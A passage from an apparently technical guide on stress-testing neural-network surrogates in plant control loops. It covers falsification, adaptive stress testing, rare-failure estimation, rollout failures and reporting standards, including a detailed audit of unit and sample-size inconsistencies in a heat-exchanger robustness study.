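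Measuring the solver's Jacobian one input at a time would take 102 extra Fluent runs, or three to six days, for each clean input. An adjoint solver avoids these runs by working backward from one output, such as the pressure drop, to compute its sensitivity to every input. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) uses adjoint sensitivities as the reference for learned models. It measures agreement by relative L2 error and cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sensitivity patterns are proportional.

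The heat-exchanger data already allow a rougher check. POD-DeepONet's column norms for the heat flux are around 10⁻¹², so its output effectively doesn't depend on the heat-flux profile. The other three surrogates respond to the profile, yet all four have nearly the same clean error. A tester could compare the flow in pairs of existing simulations with almost equal velocities and temperatures but very different peak heat fluxes. If the flow hardly differs, POD-DeepONet's insensitivity to heat flux is correct, and strong responses in the other models are suspect. If it differs noticeably, POD-DeepONet has a defect.

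## Testing the surrogate inside the control loop

Roy and colleagues tested their surrogates without a controller, so their results don't show how an error in the predicted field would affect a plant. Even a 40% error in the sideways velocity has no effect if the plant's software uses only the predicted pressure drop to set the pump. An error that lasts one second may not matter if the metal takes minutes to heat up, and an alarm that requires three bad values in a row won't go off after one. Operators can also catch a wrong prediction if they have enough time and another instrument to compare it with.

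A small prediction error can do harm if a controller keeps acting on it. Suppose a temperature is 10 kelvin below its target of 780 kelvin, and each extra watt of heating raises it by 10 kelvin. The surrogate predicts a rise of only 5 kelvin per watt, so the controller adds 2 watts and the temperature ends up 10 kelvin too high. The controller then removes 2 watts, and the temperature is 10 kelvin too low again. The predicted temperature is never off by more than about 1.3%, but the actual temperature never settles. If each watt added 12 kelvin instead, every swing would be 40% larger than the last.

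### One false prediction in a laser controller

*Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky, 2026) puts a DeepONet surrogate inside a controller for a laser that heats a steel plate. The controller has to keep the plate's highest surface temperature between 760 and 800 kelvin by adjusting the laser's power. It uses model predictive control, which means it predicts the results of many possible plans, carries out the first step of the best one, then measures again and makes a new plan.

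The surrogate's training data contained only back-and-forth and spiral paths. On a new path with a sharp reversal, where the laser returns to metal it has just heated, the surrogate's prediction was 91 kelvin too low. Such an error would reach the plate as follows:

1. A thermal camera measures the highest temperature and the temperature at the next five laser positions. These readings are correct.
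2. The surrogate receives the readings and a candidate plan of five power settings. It predicts the highest temperature after each step, but the prediction is 91 kelvin too low.
3. The controller prefers low power, so it tends to choose a plan that just keeps the predicted temperature above 760. To reach a predicted 760, it has to choose too much power.
4. The laser applies the first setting, and the plate heats toward 851 kelvin, 51 above the limit.
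5. The camera reports the higher temperature, but the next prediction is also too low while the laser is still near the corner.

Five steps take 0.6 milliseconds, so no operator could intervene. An error of 91 kelvin in the other direction would leave the metal too cool, which may spoil the part.

Halilovic and colleagues report that two surrogates with almost the same held-out error behaved very differently in the loop. They attribute the difference to the controller holding the plant in conditions that randomly varied power settings rarely produce. Adding paths with sharp corners to the training data reduced the error at the reversal to 1.4 kelvin. When they also added a 13 kelvin safety margin, the temperature stayed below the upper limit on every path they tested.

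Other studies also find that prediction error does not reliably predict how a model behaves in a loop. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) ran 14 networks inside a larger simulation and counted the steps before each run failed. The model with the largest one-step error, 0.150, lasted a median of 75 steps, while the one with the smallest, 0.023, lasted 21. Two networks trained with the same recipe lasted 56 and 397 steps. One model's easy test set made lower error seem to go with longer runs when the researchers scored each model on its own test data instead of a common set. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026), a study of controlling a simulated population of neurons, also reports a mismatch between prediction accuracy and control that came from the length of training.

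### Turning a safety requirement into a number

Falsification is a search for inputs that make a whole system break a stated requirement. The tester writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on values over time. In this notation, G[0,5] means "at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds" and F[0,2] means "at some moment within the next 2 seconds". The requirement that a temperature T never exceeds 800 kelvin in the first five seconds is

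G[0,5] (T ≤ 800)

A program then computes the requirement's robustness, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if not. At a single moment, the robustness is the margin, 800 − T. For G it is the smallest margin in the period, and for F it is the largest. If two conditions must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their values.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
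|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, temperature | 770 | 780 | 793 | 791 | 786 | 784 |
| Run A, margin | 30 | 20 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Run B, temperature | 770 | 782 | 804 | 796 | 788 | 785 |
| Run B, margin | 30 | 18 | −4 | 4 | 12 | 15 |

Run A has a robustness of 7 and meets the requirement. Run B has a robustness of −4 and breaks it.

The plant may tolerate a short spike, in which case the tester can write a different requirement:

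G[0,3] F[0,2] (T ≤ 790)

At every moment in the first three seconds, the temperature must be at or below 790 or get there within two seconds. Run B meets this requirement. Its most critical moment is at 2 seconds, when the temperature is 804, but two seconds later it is 788, so the robustness is 2. The plant's engineers have to decide which formula describes real damage, because the search will look only for violations of the formula they choose.

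The search varies the inputs over time to minimize the robustness, and stops when the robustness turns negative. To keep the problem small, the tester describes each input by its values at a few moments and interpolates between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven throttle values and three brake values describe the whole drive. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterward gives a robustness of 0.42, and full throttle throughout gives −0.21.

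For a surrogate in a plant, the ten numbers could be the errors of two sensors at five moments. The tester can use the same search methods as for single predictions, such as CMA-ES, but must simulate the whole loop for each candidate.

Differences in units can distort such a search. If a formula limits both temperature and pressure, its robustness is the numerically smaller of the two margins. With margins of 5 kelvin and 500 pascals, the robustness is 5, and the pressure would not affect the search until it came within 5 pascals of its limit. Dividing each margin by the normal range of that quantity largely solves this.

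### What falsification tools find

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems. In the 2026 falsification category, eight tools had up to 1,500 simulations per run and ten runs per requirement. The organizers checked many of the reported failures by running the inputs again. They named no winner because each tool had strengths and weaknesses (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

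In one of the two benchmarks with a neural network as the controller, the network moves a floating magnet, which must settle within about 3% of each new target position. Random search found a violation in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. Two optimizing tools, ForeSee and ATheNA, also found one every time but needed an average of 73 and 198 simulations. When the tolerance was about 4%, random search found no violation in any of its ten runs, while ForeSee found one in nine of its ten runs. Random inputs take no setting up, so a tester should try them first but not rely on them alone.

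In the other benchmark, a recurrent network controls a steam condenser and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5. No tool found a violation of this requirement in 2026. But in the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list, the tool FReaK found one in each of its ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK builds a simpler model of the system and calculates which inputs bring that model closest to failure. It did not take part in 2026, so anyone who read only that year's results could have concluded that the controller was safe.

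Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5 mini, the names of the inputs and outputs, the requirement and the results of recent simulations, and had it propose the inputs. Compared with the 2025 competition tools, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements, and for six of them its first proposal succeeded in every run. Success on the first proposal makes sense for a car, where it is easy to guess that full throttle leads to high speed.

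The results for neural controllers were weaker. The language model found a violation of the 3% magnet requirement in only one of ten runs, and never found one for the 4% version or the condenser requirement. This may be partly because each run had only 100 simulations. GLLMPro, a 2026 competition tool that uses the larger GPT-5, found a violation of the 4% version in all ten runs, but it needed 170 simulations on average and searched a more restricted set of inputs.

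In these benchmarks, the network is the controller and the plant model is a fast conventional simulation. The benchmarks are good evidence about search methods, but they don't show how often surrogates fail.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas a falsification tool may return one that requires five sensors to go wrong at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. The tester assigns a probability to every possible disturbance, such as a sensor error of a given size. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves by trial and error, then chooses a disturbance at each time step. The agent receives more reward for likely disturbances and a penalty if the run ends without a failure.

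Suppose sensor errors are normally distributed and independent from step to step. An error of x standard deviations lowers the logarithm of the probability by x²/2. A single error of 4 standard deviations therefore lowers it by 8, while four errors of 1.5 lower it by only 4.5 in total. If both sequences overheat the plant, the agent will select the second because it is about 33 times as likely. A falsification tool would select whichever made the plant hotter.

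Assuming independent errors is a problem for plants. A flow meter that reads 2 standard deviations too high for 100 steps would incur a penalty of 200, so the agent would treat an ordinary calibration mistake as practically impossible. To avoid this, the tester can draw a constant offset once per run, in addition to the noise at each step, which reduces the penalty for the same error to 2.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. With a variant called differential adaptive stress testing, they looked for cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. A plant owner could use the same approach to compare a new surrogate with the software it replaces. A failure that occurs only with the surrogate is a reason not to switch. If the old software fails too, the cause is probably in the sensors or the plant.

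In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the software of a commercial self-driving truck, treating the software as a black box. The tests introduced errors in the perceived position of a car cutting in front of the truck. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations, while an agent trained to choose the errors caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 simulations. That percentage measures how good the agent became at causing collisions, not how often the truck would crash.

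Most of the agent's collisions were similar. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 simulations, but these were more varied and much more likely to happen. In four of the nine, the truck's brakes could not have prevented the collision, so only five were failures of the planning software. Testers who want to know what to repair should sort failures this way before counting them.

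Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow instead of measuring the truck's real ones, and reasoned that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. A plant owner could do the same with the accuracy stated in an instrument's manual, although this would not cover instruments that have drifted beyond that accuracy.

### Estimating how often the loop fails

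A plant owner may also want to know the probability of failure. The simplest way to estimate it is to simulate many random runs and count the failures, but this takes too long when failures are rare. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² simulations. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would therefore require a million simulations, which would take 85 years at 45 minutes each.

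Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each such run less weight. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one run out of 1,000, but the tester includes it in half of the simulations. Each run with the fault gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 20 of 1,000 simulations fail, all with the fault, the estimated failure probability is 20 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 4 in 100,000. Counting failures directly would take about 500,000 simulations to give an equally precise estimate.

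Subset simulation divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. For example, the tester estimates how often the temperature exceeds 780, how often a run that exceeds 780 also exceeds 790, and how often a run that exceeds 790 also exceeds 800. If each probability is 10%, the probability of exceeding 800 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Companies that test self-driving cars already use similar techniques, but *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that they described a large number of variables as a key limitation.

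Both methods can miss a kind of failure entirely and return a probability that is far too low. In the competition, the tool Part-X estimated the share of possible inputs that break a requirement, with a 95% confidence interval. For two of the car benchmarks, it found violations in at least nine of ten runs but still gave an upper limit of zero for that share. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyze these intervals in depth. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a limited number of samples, which is a better basis for a safety claim.

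Even a correct estimate depends on the assumed probabilities of faults. A plant's records may support those probabilities for a worn flow meter, but nobody can assign a reliable probability to a deliberate attack. For attacks, the tester should report the worst case the search found.

### When the surrogate runs on its own output

When a surrogate uses each prediction as its next input, as in the turbulence study by Dai and colleagues, researchers call the run a rollout. A model that is accurate for one step can fail after twenty. The turbulence surrogates failed in three ways:

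- In a blow-up, the energy of the flow keeps growing.
- In a freeze, the surrogate returns almost the same field at every step.
- In statistical drift, the flow keeps moving and its energy looks normal, but other properties become wrong, such as how the energy is divided between large and small eddies.

Checking that the energy stays in a plausible range catches a blow-up, but a frozen flow can pass indefinitely because its energy is constant. Dai and colleagues used a wide range, from about one-seventh to seven times the starting energy. One version of their surrogate, retrained on states from its own rollouts, stayed in that range for 674 steps, although its flow froze at step 86. Judged by energy alone, it would have looked nearly as good as their best model, which lasted 721 steps without freezing.

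To catch freezes, they also measure how much the field changes at each step and record a failure if the change stays below 3% for three steps in a row. This requires only the surrogate's outputs. The 3% limit suits turbulence, which is always changing, but would cause false alarms in a plant running steadily, so the tester should set the limit from solver runs.

Neither check detects drift. One surrogate stayed within the energy range while its enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, reached twenty times the correct value. Testers therefore have to compare several statistics with the solver's. They can't compare the fields point by point over a long run, because turbulence is chaotic and even two correct simulations diverge if they start slightly apart. But the early failures happened too soon for chaos to explain them. Two solver runs that started 5% apart took about 120 steps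 to lose half their correlation, while the ordinary surrogate failed after 21 steps.

In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) studied rollouts on a larger scale. Several of their models are foundation models, which developers train on many physical systems and then adapt to a new one with little data. The researchers compared the average error over an early stretch of 11 frames with that over the full run of 46 or 91 frames. An error of 1 is about as bad as predicting a constant field.

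| Across 144 trained models | Early frames | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Error below 1 | 104 | 53 |
| Error above 10 | 0 | 12 |

The error over the full run was higher in 140 of the 144 cases, and the median increase was a factor of 2.04. That factor understates the error in the last frames because the full run includes the early ones.

Over the full run, at least one foundation model still beat both models trained from scratch in 21 of 24 comparisons. But early accuracy could be a very poor guide to accuracy over the full run. For flow past a cylinder, the foundation model GPhyT had an early error of 0.0054, close to the 0.0043 of a Fourier neural operator trained from scratch. Over the full run, GPhyT's error was 0.69 and the Fourier neural operator's was 0.015.

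The growth factor can't replace the error. One model's error grew by a median factor of only 1.38, but that error was already close to 1 in the early frames. Park and colleagues rightly recommend reporting the error at several horizons, its growth and the number of failed runs.

Testers should choose the rollout length based on how long the surrogate runs on its own predictions in the control loop. The laser controller gets a new camera image at every step and its surrogate predicts all five steps at once, so the surrogate never receives its own predictions. A surrogate that fills in during a two-hour loss of sensor data has to run on its own output for two hours, so a ten-minute test would provide little evidence of how it would perform.

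### Why the surrogate can't be its own test plant

A loop simulation needs a model of the plant. Using the surrogate makes the simulation fast, but if the controller uses the same surrogate, its predictions will always match the simulated results, even when they are wrong. In the laser example, the controller would choose too much power and the simulated plate would reach exactly the predicted 760 kelvin, so the test would pass even though the real plate would reach 851 kelvin.

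The problem is worse with an optimizing controller, which can exploit the surrogate's errors. In a test that uses the surrogate as the plant, the controller would appear to perform extremely well while doing so. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) recommends penalizing changes to the inputs to prevent such exploitation.

As with single predictions, the usual approach is to search with a fast model and confirm the failures on the solver. ARIsTEO, one of the competition tools, does this by building an approximation of a slow simulation, searching the approximation for failures and running each one on the original. If the original doesn't reproduce a failure, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation.

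Confirmation removes false alarms, but it can't find failures that the fast model doesn't produce. The overheating at the corner is one such failure, because it happens only when the plant differs from the surrogate. Some passing runs must therefore go to the solver too, especially those that came close to a limit. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a related approach to estimating failure probabilities, in which a surrogate helps choose which conditions to simulate.

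If the solver is fast enough, it should simulate the plant throughout testing, as Halilovic and colleagues did. Their solver needs about 41 seconds for a full laser run, so 1,500 runs would take around 17 hours plus the controller's own computing time. Using the solver throughout is impractical for a plant like the heat exchanger if every time step requires a new 45-minute solution, because a single run of 100 steps would take 75 hours. In that case, the tester can search with a coarser or simpler physical model built independently of the surrogate, and use the solver only to confirm the results.

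The solver is also only a model of the plant. In the laser study, it supplied noise-free temperatures instead of real camera readings, so the 13-kelvin margin may be too small for real equipment. Before deployment, the tester should first connect the actual control hardware to the simulated plant, which can reveal delays and rounding errors. The tester should then repeat the most important failures on a test rig where overheating can't hurt anyone.

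## Reporting results so that others can check them

A plant owner usually can't rerun the searches behind a test report, so the owner has to judge from the report whether the failures are real and how much confidence a pass justifies. A good report includes enough detail for a second team to repeat the test, and enough raw numbers for a careful reader to find mistakes without repeating it.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a widely used checklist that deals mainly with image classifiers. They ask for a precise threat model, the accuracy on clean inputs, every attack setting, and a curve of success rate against perturbation size. They wrote the list for white-box tests and warn against following it blindly, because a useless defense could satisfy every item.

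Engineers who build physics simulations have separate standards for credibility, which go back at least to a 1998 guide for fluid dynamics. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), Jakeman, Barba and colleagues adapt these standards to neural networks in 16 recommendations. They ask developers to state what the model is for, document every transformation of the data, measure how much results vary between random seeds, and publish negative results. The recommendations cover ordinary prediction, not deliberate attacks, so a stress test needs both lists.

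### A form filled in for the heat-exchanger study

The table draws on both lists. The middle column shows what the heat-exchanger researchers published, and the last column shows what else a reader would need in order to check the results.

| Item | Published | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Layer sizes, training settings and seed for four networks | NOMAD's size (2.1 or 2.7 million parameters); number of training runs (1,236 or 1,082) |
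| Threat model | An attacker who can falsify up to k inputs and query without limit | The instrument or program behind each input |
| Input limits | One standard deviation around each input's training mean | Any limit on the shape of the heat-flux profile |
| Comparison | Perturbed output against clean output | The solver's answer for any perturbed input |
| Error units | Physical units for clean errors | Units for errors under attack |
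| Success threshold | 10% to 40%, mainly 30% | What would go wrong in a plant at 30% |
| Queries per input | At most 6,000 × k, plus fine-tuning | The number each search used |
| Inputs tested | 310 for every model and budget | An explanation for rates that don't fit 310 |
| Baselines | 50 random tries per input; a gradient attack with 100 steps | Baselines with as many queries as the main search |
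| Intervals | 95% intervals at the 30% threshold | Intervals that match 310 inputs |
| Seeds | Five searches per model and budget | The number of inputs in this test; attacks on retrained networks |
| Failed searches | Success rates and plots of all errors | The largest error found for each input |
| Code and data | Available on request | A public copy |

Many papers on surrogates would leave more gaps than the heat-exchanger study. Jakeman and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of 76 papers on machine learning for fluid flow used weak baselines to claim that they beat standard methods. Of 232 abstracts in the same survey, 94.8% reported only positive results. The heat-exchanger researchers published their pseudocode, intervals and detailed tables, along with results that don't favor their method, such as the gradient attack's higher success rate on NOMAD. The checks below are possible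 only because they published these details.

The model version is harder to record when the tester has only black-box access. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the model they tested, but a buyer can't release or even identify a vendor's weights. The buyer can instead record the product's version number and save its outputs for, say, 20 fixed inputs. If the device later returns different outputs for those inputs, the vendor has changed the model and the old results may no longer apply.

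### Thresholds, raw results and code

Jakeman and colleagues recommend setting acceptance criteria with the model's users for its particular purpose. For the heat exchanger, the operators might decide that a predicted pressure drop 200 pascals too low would lead them to run the pump too slowly. With 200 pascals as the threshold, the success rate is the share of tested conditions in which a perturbation could cause that mistake. A 30% change in a field of 15,908 numbers doesn't show whether the operators would make it.

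Readers may need different thresholds, so the tester should publish the largest error found for every input, including those where the search failed. For the heat-exchanger study, this would be a file of about a megabyte with 4,960 rows, each listing the clean input's number, the perturbation, the error, the seed, the number of queries used and the reason the search stopped.

A file like this also lets readers combine attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most damaging attack for each input and then averaging over inputs, instead of averaging each attack separately. On NOMAD with ten altered inputs, the gradient attack succeeded on 41 of 50 inputs and differential evolution on 33. If both attacks were run on the same 50 inputs, at least one succeeded on between 41 and 50 of them. The published rates can't narrow this range, but per-input results would give the exact number.

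The tester should also vary the limit on the perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares defenses across perturbation sizes and finds that some pairs reverse in rank beyond the usual reference size. The heat-exchanger study varies the number of altered inputs but always allows the same range for their values. A buyer whose instruments can be wrong by at most half that range can't tell from the study which of the four models would do best.

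Publishing the attack code matters because it lets others check the code for errors. *AttackBench* (2024) tested 102 attacks under a common limit on queries and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack also gave inconsistent results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that such inconsistencies can create a false sense of security, since a broken attack makes a model look robust. Rewriting code from a paper's description is also slow. Carlini and colleagues mention one review of published defenses in which reimplementing the defenses took five times as long as testing them.

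Windmann and colleagues set a good example with SensorFault-Bench, which comes with public code, documented access to the data, and guides for repeating and extending the tests. They also state that a good score is evidence of robustness only to the faults in the benchmark, and that a plant still has to test against its own recorded faults.

If a working plant uses the surrogate, the tester should send the perturbations that break the surrogate to the owner and the vendor rather than publish them, but can still publish the search code and summary results. This restriction doesn't apply to the heat-exchanger models, because no plant uses them.

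### Are the clean and attacked errors in the same units?

The most striking comparison in the heat-exchanger study is a rise in error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, or 25- to 42-fold. The clean errors are in physical units. The study doesn't give units for the errors under attack but, judging from its published tables, they are probably in the scaled units used for training.

The pressure errors reported for successful attacks were almost certainly calculated in scaled units rather than pascals. The average error is between 51% and 73% in every row of the detailed results (the text gives 53% to 73%). In pascals, a 60% error would be a shift of about 60,000, or 15 times the 3,930-pascal span of the training data. The standard deviation of values within that span can't exceed half of it, so the shift would be at least 30 standard deviations. But every successful single-input attack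 passed a monitor that raises an alarm at three standard deviations.

MIMONet's validation loss is a mean squared error of 0.012. Its square root implies a clean error of about 11% or more in scaled units. The table shows the same calculation for all four models.

| Model | Clean error, published | Clean error in scaled units, at least about | Largest output change | Rise, published | Rise in scaled units, at most about |
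|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 11.0% | 38.3% | 25.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 11.0% | 47.7% | 31.8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 11.4% | 62.8% | 41.9-fold | 5.5-fold |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 11.8% | 37.0% | 24.7-fold | 3.1-fold |

If this is right, the largest errors under attack are at most about three to six times the clean errors. That is still a reason to investigate, but it would give a plant owner a very different impression.

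The comparison also has two smaller problems. The published increases are calculated by dividing by 1.5% for all four models instead of by each model's own clean error. They also compare an average with a maximum, since the clean error is a mean over test inputs, while the figures of 37% to 63% are the largest changes found for each model. The average change among successful attacks was 24% to 42%.

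Even the clean errors are hard to reconcile with each other. MIMONet's published pressure error is 0.82%, the lowest of its four outputs. At 100,000 pascals, that is 820 pascals, about a fifth of the span of pressures in the data. In scaled units the error is 0.42, or 0.17 squared. Even if the three velocity components were perfect, the mean squared error over the four outputs would be 0.044, nearly four times the published 0.012. If the clean errors are instead in scaled units, an error of 1.34% would give a mean squared error of no more than about 0.0002, far below 0.012.

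So at least one of the published numbers, or its description, is probably wrong. The researchers could check this by computing both errors in both units from the same saved outputs. Other testers can avoid the problem by reporting the error for each output separately, in physical units, next to that output's span. For MIMONet, a scaled pressure error of 0.11 would become "215 pascals, or 5.5% of the span".

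### How many inputs did the researchers test?

A success rate from a limited number of inputs is only an estimate. If a search succeeds on 36.1% of 310 inputs, its success rate over all similar inputs could be somewhat higher or lower. The heat-exchanger researchers express this uncertainty with the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate would be at most 1.96 standard deviations away, where the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n inputs. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

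(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler formula r ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n), this one still gives a sensible interval when the search succeeds on all inputs or none.

For a rate of 36.1% among 310 inputs, the interval runs from 31.0% to 41.6%. The study's interval, 27.2% to 46.0%, is almost twice as wide. The same formula can also be used to calculate the number of inputs from a rate and its interval. The table includes this calculation for six of the eight intervals that are too wide.

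| Model and budget | Published rate | Published interval | Interval for 310 inputs | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet, k = 3 | 13.1% | 8.6–19.3% | 9.8–17.3% | 20 of 153 |
| MIMONet, k = 10 | 36.1% | 27.2–46.0% | 31.0–41.6% | 35 of 97 |
| NOMAD, k = 1 | 8.6% | 5.6–13.0% | 6.0–12.2% | 19 of 221 |
| NOMAD, k = 10 | 62.3% | 53.1–70.6% | 56.8–67.5% | 71 of 114 |
| S-DeepONet, k = 5 | 100% | 95.2–100% | 98.8–100% | 76 of 76 |
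| POD-DeepONet, k = 10 | 29.6% | 21.8–38.8% | 24.8–34.9% | 32 of 108 |

Division supports these counts. Out of 310 inputs, 40 successes are 12.9% and 41 are 13.2%, so no whole number of successes gives 13.1%. No whole number gives 8.6% or 29.6% either, but all three rates match the counts in the last column. Over all 16 combinations of model and budget, the counts that fit the reported rates add up to about 3,600 searches, not the 4,960 that the study states.

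Perhaps some searches crashed or ran out of computing time. That would matter if the missing inputs differed from the rest. For MIMONet with k = 10, results for 213 inputs seem to be missing. The success rate over all 310 inputs would be 11% if the search had failed on all the missing ones and 80% if it had succeeded on all of them. These extremes are unlikely, but a report should include the number of searches that didn't finish so that readers can judge how much the missing results matter.

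The study's best-known success rate, 94.5% for S-DeepONet at k = 3, passes this check. It corresponds to 293 of 310 inputs, and its interval of 91.4% to 96.5% is correct for that count.

The test of random seeds probably used fewer inputs too. With 50 inputs, every success rate is a multiple of 2 percentage points. If four of five runs agree and the fifth differs by one input, the standard deviation is 0.8 points. That value appears four times in the study's table of seeds and is the smallest nonzero value there. The other values also fit 50 inputs. With 310 inputs, the smallest possible nonzero standard deviation would be 0.13 points.

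Even a correct interval covers only the uncertainty from testing a sample of inputs. It doesn't allow for damaging perturbations that the search missed, so the true share of vulnerable inputs can lie above the upper end. Other factors can also change the result. For MIMONet with three altered inputs, the attack's success rate at the 30% threshold is 13.1% in the main results, 16% in the comparison with the gradient attack, and 20.4% in the appendix on theory. The 16% probably comes from a subset of 50 inputs, but the paper doesn't explain the 20.4%, which lies outside the published interval for the 13.1%.

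### What it means to find no failure

If 310 random cases produce no failures, the true failure rate among such cases is below 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.96%, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 0.0096)³¹⁰, or about 5%. The 95% Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 1.2% because it splits the 5% allowed error between its two ends, so testers should report which method they used.

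The limit falls slowly as the number of cases grows. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The heat-exchanger researchers tried 50 random perturbations of three values on each of 310 inputs, and none changed NOMAD's output by more than 30%. With 15,500 tries, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.02% of such perturbations succeed on these inputs. That limit does not apply to someone who searches for failures, and differential evolution found a successful perturbation for 22.6% of the inputs. Both results can be correct because random testing measures how common damaging perturbations are, while the 22.6% measures how often a search can find one.

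A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence about what other searches would find. With three altered inputs, the gradient attack succeeded on none of 50 inputs for POD-DeepONet. A tester who had run only that attack could have reported, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed on fewer than 6% of similar inputs. That bound would have been correct for the gradient attack, but differential evolution succeeded on 34% of inputs.

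An error that is lower under attack than on clean inputs can indicate a problem. In the follow-up study on Burgers' equation, Roy and colleagues report that their best surrogate had an error of 0.83% under attack and 1.21% on clean inputs. The search range included a bump of height zero, which leaves the input unchanged, so the worst-case error for an input can't be lower than its clean error. Either the two figures cover different inputs, or the search didn't find the worst case.

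Testers can make a result of zero failures more convincing by planting a failure and checking whether the search finds it. Carlini and colleagues suggest running new attacks on models that the tester has broken on purpose. With black-box access, a tester can do this by writing a small program that passes inputs to the surrogate and corrupts its output under a chosen condition, for example when heat-flux values 40 and 41 are both high and value 97 is low. A result of zero on the real surrogate is more convincing if the search finds the planted failure in 19 of 20 runs than if it finds it in 2 of 20.

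The report should then describe the result in full, for example: "Differential evolution with 18,000 queries per input found no error above 200 pascals on 310 inputs. The largest error found was 140 pascals." Claiming that "the model is robust to three-sensor attacks" would go well beyond this evidence.

### How results change as later papers cite them

Many people will read about a test only in later papers, whose summaries may not match the original. The follow-up on Burgers' equation describes the heat-exchanger study's results differently from the study itself, although it appeared only a month later, in April 2026, and all three of its authors had worked on the earlier study.

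| | Heat-exchanger study | Summary in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 1.28% to 1.52% | Below 0.001% in the introduction, about 1.5% later |
| Rise in error under attack | 25- to 42-fold | Five orders of magnitude in the introduction |
| Success rate across the four models | 8.6% to 100% at the main threshold | Above 98% |
| Perturbations | Up to ten separately replaced values | Smooth bumps, described as following the earlier study |
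| Effective perturbation dimension | Calculated from column norms | Defined by the decay of singular values |
| Multi-fidelity training | Not proposed | Credited to the earlier study |

The 98% figure is the most likely to mislead a plant owner. All four models exceed 98% when the threshold is 10% and the search may change three or more inputs. At the main threshold of 30%, only S-DeepONet exceeds 98%, and only when the search may change five or ten inputs. If the unit calculation above is right, a 10% change is also smaller than the models' ordinary error on clean inputs, so passing that threshold is weak evidence that an attack does harm.

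The clean error of 0.001% can't come from rounding the published values, which are more than a thousand times larger. A rise of five orders of magnitude from there would mean an error of 100%, but the largest change in the heat-exchanger study was 63%. Roy and colleagues may have taken some of these statements from an earlier draft with different experiments. The mistakes don't affect the follow-up's own measurements, which come from a different equation and different models. But those come from single training runs without error bars, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who cites the measurements should mention that too.

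A tester can make such mistakes less likely by putting the conditions in the same sentence as the result. For example, "With three altered inputs, the search changed S-DeepONet's output by more than 30% in scaled units on 293 of 310 test inputs" is harder to misquote than "The search succeeded in 94.5% of cases." The tester should also number each version of the report and list what changed, so that a later paper can cite the version it used. Anyone who uses a cited result to make a decision about a plant should look it up in the original tables.

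## Repairing the model and deciding whether to deploy it

A developer can often repair a surrogate by adding the failures from a stress test to its training data. The developer needs to run the solver again on each perturbed input, because the answer for the original input may no longer be correct. For example, if the solver computes 2x and the test raises an input from 10 to 12, the correct answer changes from 20 to 24. Training on 20 would teach the surrogate to ignore a real change in the plant.

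Dai and colleagues measured that about 94% of a typical surrogate error remains after one step, so the answer for the unperturbed input would be wrong by nearly the whole perturbation. That answer is sometimes nearly right, for example when viscosity quickly smooths out a fine-grained disturbance in a turbulent flow.

Retraining can only reduce the model error, so even a perfectly repaired surrogate will follow a false sensor reading.

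### What retraining achieved

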